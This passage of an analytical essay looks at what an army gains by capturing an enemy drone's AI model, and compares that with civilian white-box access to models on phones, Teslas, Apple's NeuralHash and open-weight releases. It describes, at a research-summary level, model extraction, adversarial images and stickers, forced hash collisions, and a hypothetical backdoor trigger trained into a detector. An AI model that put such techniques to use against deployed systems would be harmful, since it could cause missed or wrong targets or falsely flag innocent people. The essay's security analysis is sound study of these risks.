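w ← w − η ∇_w L(f(x; w), y)

Here ∇_w L shows how the error L changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. Fine-tuning changes the weights and keeps the image fixed, whereas an attacker who wants to fool the model changes the image instead.

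If the 5 million frames on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform took ten seconds each to label, labeling them all would take about 13,900 hours, or seven years for one full-time worker. Someone who captured a model trained on those frames would get part of the benefit of that work, but not the frames themselves.

A drone's target-recognition model, however, mostly learns what vehicles and buildings look like from the air, so "operational decisions" overstates its content. The captor could also start from a public model, as CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly do, and would then gain only what the enemy's training added to it. That gain may be small for an army with plenty of its own combat footage, but it could be much larger for an ally that has none.

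A captured model has also been trained to find its new owner's equipment. Ukraine, for example, would have to retrain a Russian detector before it was safe to use near Ukrainian troops. Both sides use many of the same trucks and older armored vehicles, which makes the model easier to adapt but more likely to attack Ukrainian vehicles.

A captor with a working drone but no access to its model's weights could have the drone label the captor's own footage, then train a different model on those labels. The new model would reproduce some of the enemy model's mistakes along with its abilities.

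White acknowledges that a captured platform may hold only a fraction of the capability, because many military AI systems depend on cloud computing and constantly updated data. Seizing a server could yield many models without capturing any weapons. The idea of inherited experience probably fits such a server better than a drone.

Russia's capture of the Hornet, an American-made AI strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes, illustrates the difficulty. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia took one apart and reverse-engineered the hardware but did not get the software that makes it work. The article does not explain how anyone outside Russia knows this. At least some of the software must be on board for the drone to recognize targets itself, so Russia's failure to get it would mean that crash damage, encryption or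 something else prevented its recovery. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russia has accumulated the remains of a large number of Hornets, which gives it many chances to try again.

### The law on capturing and reusing a model

White relies first on the 1907 Hague Regulations, an early treaty code for war on land. Article 53 allows an army to seize movable state property that may be used for military operations, and White sees little reason to treat a weapon's software differently from its hardware. On this view, a captor may extract and study the model just as it may dismantle a radar.

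That conclusion seems right, but Article 53 is not the best support for it for a crashed drone. Its text, available from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, applies to "an army of occupation", so it would more naturally cover a server that an invading army finds in an occupied city than a Molniya that lands in Ukrainian-held Zaporizhzhia. Article 23(g) applies to fighting more generally and permits the seizure of enemy property when the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Article 24 permits measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy. Customary law also lets a party to an international conflict seize the other side's military equipment as war booty. *Booty of war*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes this rule among its legal sources.

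Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to the use of a captured model. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the protocol but cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out these reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties, though both review their weapons.

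White asks whether a captured model becomes a new weapon once the captor has substantially retrained it. Under the ICRC's guide to weapons reviews, a state should review any weapon it is acquiring for the first time, even if the technology is not new. A captor that plans to field a captured model should therefore review it whether or not the model has been retrained.

White's question matters more for later changes. Buchan argues that only a material change requires another review, while some governments and scholars want reviews throughout a system's life. By Buchan's standard, adding pictures of the same trucks in snow to the training data would probably not require another review, but teaching an anti-vehicle drone to attack people would. Frequent retraining makes this a practical problem. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a 2025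 workshop on how armies could review weapons they had to modify quickly because an enemy was deceiving them.

The captor's review would also be harder than the original owner's. According to Buchan, reviewers need to understand how developers trained and tested a system. A captor with only the weights has no records of that work, so it would have to run its own tests or restrict how its forces use the weapon, for instance by requiring direct human control.

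### Reaching the rest of the fleet

Having the weights of a drone's target-recognition model does not give a captor control of other drones. The model only labels images. Commands arrive over a radio link, and the flight software accepts them from anyone who can prove they are authorized. A captor with the weights might be able to hide a truck from the drone but could not order the drone to turn back. Someone with the right key might be able to give that order without the model.

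If every drone in a batch uses the same secret key to check its commands, a captor who reads the key from one drone could send commands that the others would accept until the owner changed the key. Giving each drone its own key would limit the damage to the captured drone. Stored credentials, such as a password for a military network, could be even more valuable, because the network may hold far more information than the drone.

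A software flaw affects every drone that runs the same program, whatever its keys. A captor could find the flaw by reading the code or experimenting on a working unit, and the owner would have to update every drone to remove it. None of this requires the weights, but the captor would need a way to reach the other drones, and the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for receiving commands. The V2U that Ukraine found in February 2026 had a mesh modem, so it would be more likely to contain network keys.

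In the best-documented case of this kind, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that Russian military hackers known as Sandworm had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and tried to use the tablets' existing access to enter the army's combat data system. The SBU identified nearly ten samples of malware and said it had blocked the attempt. The head of its cyber department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that some hacker groups had moved closer to the front to steal tablets.

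Part of this account has good outside support. Ukrinform's *Russia trying to steal information from Ukrainian military through malware* describes a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners on malware that Sandworm used against the Ukrainian military's Android devices. The capture of the tablets and the success of the defense are the SBU's own claims. The case shows that one side thought captured devices were worth using to attack a wider network, but the devices were not weapons.

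A drone fleet can also be vulnerable even if no drone is captured. OODA Loop's *Hack Allows Drone Takeover Via 'ExpressLRS' Protocol* describes a flaw in a popular radio-control system that could let an outsider take over a drone. The system is open source, so researchers could study it without recovering a drone. The flaw was in the link between transmitter and receiver, so an AI model on board would not have affected it.

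### Malware and false data aimed at the captor

A captor has to connect a drone to a computer to read its files, which gives the drone's owner a chance to strike back. Russian forces have complained that Ukraine puts malware on its first-person-view drones for this purpose. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* traces the story to a pro-Ukrainian X user and the Telegram channel of a Russian drone-pilot training project. The channel claimed that one type of malware burns out the computer's USB port and another blocks attempts to reprogram the drone. A third supposedly stays hidden until Russians fly the drone, then lets Ukraine take control or reveals the pilot's location.

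Forbes also reported the story, and Euromaidan Press repeated it, but the evidence cited is a video on social media and a Reddit post. The reports therefore only weakly confirm one another, and none includes an independent examination of an infected drone. Software that blocks reprogramming is plausible because a simple lock would be enough. Burning out a port would probably take special hardware, and revealing a pilot's position would require a working transmitter. Ukraine also benefits if Russians merely believe the story, because they then have to inspect every drone on an isolated computer, which slows any analysis, including the extraction of a model.

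The owner could also leave false information for the captor to find. In *Secret Note in Downed Shahed Drone Reveals Russia’s New Telegram-Control Tactics*, Litnarovych describes a handwritten note found in a Shahed that explained a new Russian method of controlling the drones. According to the article, a sympathetic insider presumably wrote the note, but Russian intelligence could have written it instead. Whoever wrote it, Ukraine could test its claims by examining the next Shaheds it recovered.

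False files would be harder to expose if the owner put them on every drone. A drive like the V2U's has room for terrain images of a city the drones will never fly over, and a defender who trusted those images might move interceptors to the wrong place. The captor's best protection is to check which files the guidance software opens. The model the software runs is harder to fake, because the drone needs it to find real targets.

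The owner could still put a trap in a working model. It could train the network to ignore any vehicle with a particular mark, then paint that mark on its own vehicles. If the enemy captured the weights and reused them, its new drones might not detect those vehicles. Such a trap can survive fine-tuning, and ordinary tests would miss it unless the test pictures included the mark. This is a hypothetical risk for captured weapons, but it gives an army a reason to prefer a clean public model to one that the enemy has trained. The owner would also take a risk, because an enemy who discovered the mark could paint it on its own trucks.

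## How often civilian attackers have the same access

How often civilian attackers have white-box access depends on the system they attack. Any civilian can download a public model, as can an army that does not trust a captured one. People who buy phones and cars can also take apart the models inside them.

### Phones and home devices

Anyone can download an Android app and open its files on a computer. Nayan, Guo and colleagues did this for *SoK* (2024), a review for the USENIX Security conference. They found about 16,500 AI models in about 210,000 apps dating from 2020 onward, and could read 48.81 percent of the models immediately because the developers had not protected them.

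Many apps contain the same model. After the researchers removed duplicates, about 3,000 models remained, and 33.83 percent of those were readable. Unprotected models had about eight copies each on average, compared with about four for protected ones, possibly because developers see little point in encrypting a model they downloaded from a public website. This lower percentage is therefore probably the better guide to how often an attacker gets something the owner wanted to keep secret.

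Nayan and colleagues suspect that protection is lacking because most tools work only with one manufacturer's products or a few model formats. Slow decryption does not explain it, since a Pixel 6 phone needed only 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte model.

Where developers used encryption, it worked better than one might expect. An attacker can still try to copy the decrypted model from the phone's memory while the app is running. Nayan and colleagues tried this on ten encrypted models with a published tool and got no complete, usable copies. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model.

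The tool had worked much better in the study that introduced it. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), that study found that 41 percent of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that models could still be extracted from 66 percent of the protected apps. If both figures held for all such apps, a determined attacker could get models from about 80 percent of them. The later failure involved only ten models, but it suggests that extraction tools go out of date as apps and model formats change.

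An attacker who has a model file still has to work out what input it takes and what its outputs mean. *NeuroDeX* cites an automated tool, DeMistify, that could run 82.73 percent of the models it extracted. Phone apps also usually store models in a form that can only produce answers, without the functions for calculating gradients. Researchers have written software to restore these functions, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports successful conversion of 92.6 percent of 244 models from real apps.

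Apple builds hundreds of models into its operating systems, for tasks such as sorting text messages and ranking search results. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files, mostly from system software that Apple distributes publicly, and found readable weights or other learned values in 368 of them, or 32 percent. That count may be somewhat high, because the test for one common format looked for plausible numbers in a sample of each weight file, and in 43 of the 281 files that passed, the sample contained a single repeated value.

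The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a form that runs on an ordinary Mac. Across these and 66 other model files, they compared the answers to normal and altered inputs more than 77,000 times. Adding invisible characters changed one spam filter's answer for 13 of 20 text messages. This trick does not require the weights, but having the filter let the researchers test it without sending anyone a message. A captor could likewise test a pattern privately on a captured drone.

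Home devices can share models with phones. Of 100 compiled models in the Apple TV software, 84 matched models from Apple's other systems. An attacker could therefore study that software to learn about the phone, much as one captured drone may reveal the model used in several others. There is less evidence for other home devices, such as smart speakers.

Agyemang and colleagues told Apple about a crash and two leaks of internal information, and Apple answered that none of the three crossed a security boundary. They did not report that outsiders can read the weights, so Apple's reply does not show whether the company objects to this.

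An attacker also needs more than a copy of a model to harm someone else who uses it. In *SoK*, a second review with the same short title, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that used similar public models and succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. But they caution that "local model exposure does not directly translate into system-level exploitability". One reason is that the phone's user normally decides what to photograph, so the attacker has to find a way to get an altered picture to the model.

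This obstacle is much smaller for an army that captures an enemy drone. The drone's camera films whatever that army has put on the ground, so the army already controls much of the model's input. This makes it easier to present misleading images to a drone than to a phone, though a model may be easier to extract from a phone.

### Cars

A car's cameras also film things that strangers can change. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how a Chinese security team, Tencent Keen Security Lab, gained full control of a Tesla Model S's driver-assistance computer and studied it. The computer's software was unencrypted. The team examined the networks that detect rain and lane markings, then designed an image that turned on the wipers, as well as road stickers that led the car toward the oncoming lane.

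The researchers needed access to one car to understand its software, but they did not have to break into a car to fool it with the image or the stickers. Capturing one drone to fool others would work the same way.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla called the wiper test unrealistic because the researchers had put a television in front of the windshield. It said the lane test was not a real-world concern because drivers can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla's updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main flaw that gave the team control of the computer.

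Later Tesla computers had more protection, but a group from Berlin got past some of it in 2023. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, CCC's summary of their talk at a hackers' congress that December, reports that briefly disturbing the computer's power supply could give them full control. They extracted program code, user data and a key that identifies the individual car to Tesla's servers. The summary does not mention the weights.

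In *Glitching AP4*, a follow-up study, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Tesla encrypts its networks' weights and decrypts them only inside a protected area of memory. The power-supply attack still worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or roughly once every six seconds at about 33 attempts a second, although the team tested only one processor. Their slides list the key to the weights among the things an attacker can extract. They do not report decrypting a whole network, and they warn that the opportunity for outsiders to analyze the system is closing.

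Older Tesla computers have become easier to open. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, CCC's summary of a December 2025 talk, describes a flaw in every Nvidia Tegra X2 chip that no software update can repair. The speaker started with a discontinued headset, then showed that the method also worked on two older versions of Tesla's computer. Nvidia used the same chip in the Jetson TX2, a predecessor of the Orin modules found in Russian drones. The flaw is not known to affect Orin, but it shows that a widely sold chip's protection can fail permanently years after its release.

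The closest civilian parallel to recovering a wrecked drone followed a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data showing what the car's cameras had detected. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computer from the police and hired a hacker to examine a copy of its contents. In October 2024 the hacker found the data within minutes, even though the car had marked it for deletion.

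The files had survived a violent crash and five years in storage. They were crash records, so recovering them does not show that the hacker also had the weights of Tesla's networks. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened its controls and that such files could not be recovered after a crash today.

Anyone who can afford a Tesla, or a used computer from one, can therefore have the hardware, but few owners have the skills to get readable weights out of a recent Tesla. An army that has recovered a well-protected weapon is in a similar position. A Tesla from 2018 was more like the unencrypted Molniyas.

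### NeuralHash, from extraction to false matches

Outsiders took Apple's NeuralHash model from a device, for example, and used its weights to fool it. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. NeuralHash would turn each picture into a short fingerprint for comparison with those of known abuse images.

A developer soon found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, which iPhones were already running, and published a working reconstruction. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), another user then produced a collision, two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) predicted that people would next make harmless pictures that NeuralHash classified as prohibited.

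Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how easy this was. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac. It has a network M with 1.8 million weights, which turns a picture x into 128 numbers, and a fixed table B that converts these into 96 numbers:

y = B · M(x)

Each positive number in y becomes a 1 in the fingerprint, and each negative number becomes a 0. To force a false match, an attacker has to alter the picture until all 96 numbers have the right sign. Someone with M and B can use gradients to calculate which changes move the numbers toward those signs.

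The researchers tried this on 10,000 ordinary photographs, using the fingerprints of dog pictures in place of a database of illegal images. They forced a match for 90.81 percent of them, after an average of about 1,190 small steps. The altered photographs often had patches of odd color, but many of these were hard to notice.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later showed, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, that some false matches can be found without the weights. They treated NeuralHash as a black box and calculated fingerprints for pictures of faces. With an ideal 96-bit fingerprint, finding two pictures that match should take about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) calculations, but they found several matches after about 2¹⁶ (65,536).

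Searching without the weights produces whichever two faces happen to match. With white-box access to the weights, Struppek and colleagues could instead start with one picture and aim for the fingerprint of another. An attacker would need that control to frame a particular person with an innocent-looking picture.

The practical effect was still limited. Apple said it would use a different version from the extracted one, which is the same defense as replacing a captured drone's model. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the first collision was unsurprising and changed little. Fooling the network would also not have been enough, because Apple planned to act only after an account had accumulated a number of matches and people had reviewed them. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security, so nobody could test the attack against the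 finished system. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

### Open-weight models

An attacker has white-box access to an open-weight model from the day the developer publishes it, without having to buy a device or break any protection. These models are capable enough for serious use, since the best of them are only some months behind the strongest closed models. Some are small enough for phones, including two versions of Google's Gemma 4 that Huang, Zheng and colleagues mention.

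The developer can publish an improved version but cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Any business that builds a product on the old version has to assume that attackers can study that version in private. Even if the business trains the model further and keeps the new weights secret, attackers still have gray-box access, which can be enough for a successful attack.

Armies that use open-weight models are in the same position. Bondar finds that Russia builds government and military applications on existing models instead of trying to build the largest general-purpose models itself. Its developers adapt Llama and Mistral, from Western companies, and Qwen and DeepSeek, from Chinese ones. This is a practical choice because Russia has limited access to advanced computing, according to its national AI strategy. Ukraine can download the same starting models without capturing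 anything.

If a Russian system used a public model, Ukraine would still need to know which model and version it was, and how the system's developers had changed it. A captured device could reveal this even if its weights were encrypted, for instance through a file name or an unprotected program. Ukraine could then find the public version of the model.

Civilian products are another source of access. Bondar reports that Russia's most successful uses of AI come from companies that sell to both civilian and military customers and retrain their models on data from both. If such a company uses closely related models in both product lines, an opponent may learn a good deal about the military model by buying the civilian product. The Lancet's manufacturer may be such a company.

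### Closed online models

Civilian attackers are least likely to have white-box access to closed models that companies run on their own servers. Customers have only black-box access, and the company can limit their queries or close their accounts. Outsiders get white-box access only if somebody steals or leaks the weights.

If military AI mostly used models of this kind on equipment at the front, capture would give an enemy access that civilian attackers almost never have. The public accounts of captured weapons from Iran and Ukraine include no such case. The AI reported in the V2U and the Molniya is a small image detector based on a public design.

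Size is one reason. Companies do not usually publish the size of their largest models, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, thousands of times more than the largest standard YOLOv5. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, but running the model quickly requires far more processing power and memory than a cheap drone can carry.

A command post, a ship or a large aircraft could carry such a computer. An enemy can capture those too, as China did when the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan. Losing a leading closed model this way could be much more serious than losing a drone's target detector, because the model would have many other uses and would be very expensive to replace.

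Most military users of a closed model do not need its weights nearby. A tablet that sends questions to a distant server contains a login and perhaps some old conversations. Someone who captures the tablet has black-box access until the owner cancels the login. Russian hackers reportedly sought similar access to Ukraine's combat data system through captured tablets.

Some closed models are also moving onto users' devices. *TZ-LLM* (2025) reports that language models are increasingly run on phones, which avoids network delays and keeps users' data private. It warns that users who remove a phone's software restrictions could obtain a model that cost millions of dollars to develop, and proposes keeping the model inside a protected part of the phone's processor. A company that keeps its largest model on a server may therefore still put a smaller one on customers' devices.

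### What remains different in war

These studies show what attackers could obtain but do not measure how many use it. Someone who wants a chatbot to break its rules has little reason to extract weights from a phone. But white-box access is common enough outside war that it does not by itself distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

| System | Who can obtain it | What they usually hold | What the owner can update | Possible harm if somebody fools it |
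|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-guided drone | The opposing army and its allies | Parts or readable files, possibly the weights | Drones still in storage or production | A missed target, or an attack on the wrong one |
| Phone | Anyone who buys it or downloads its software | A working unit, and often the weights | Most connected phones | Often minor, but serious if the model checks identity or health |
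| Car | Anyone who buys the car or its computer | A working unit, and the weights only with specialist skill | Most connected cars | A crash, unless the driver intervenes |
| Open-weight model | Anyone | The weights | Future versions, but not downloaded copies | Depends on the product built on it |
| Closed online service | Customers can use it, but only a thief gets the weights | Neither the device nor the weights | The whole service at once | Depends on its use, though the company can shut it off |

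Errors by AI systems often have worse consequences in war. A spam filter that misreads a message wastes a user's time. A driver can correct a car that drifts out of its lane, but an autonomous drone has nobody aboard or on the radio to correct its choice of target. Fooling the drone can also save lives by making it miss, so whether the error counts as harm depends partly on which side one is on. Some civilian errors, especially in cars and medicine, are just as dangerous.

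The attacker's motive matters more. The Tencent team reported the flaws it found to Tesla, and most of the other researchers published their results, so manufacturers had a chance to fix the problems. An army that finds a weakness in an enemy's drone has a strong reason to keep it secret. Criminals who attack phones or cars may also keep flaws secret, but they seldom have a state's laboratories or a reason to spend months on a single target detector.

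The owner also loses contact with a captured weapon. Apple cannot retrieve an iPhone from a researcher, but it can send a corrected model to other iPhones over the internet. Tesla has more control, because its newer cars must get the key to their networks' weights from the company's servers. In principle, Tesla could refuse to send a key for new weights to a car it knew somebody had tampered with. A drone without a radio link cannot receive a key after launch. Once the enemy has it, the owner cannot lock it, update it or find out whether anyone has read its weights.
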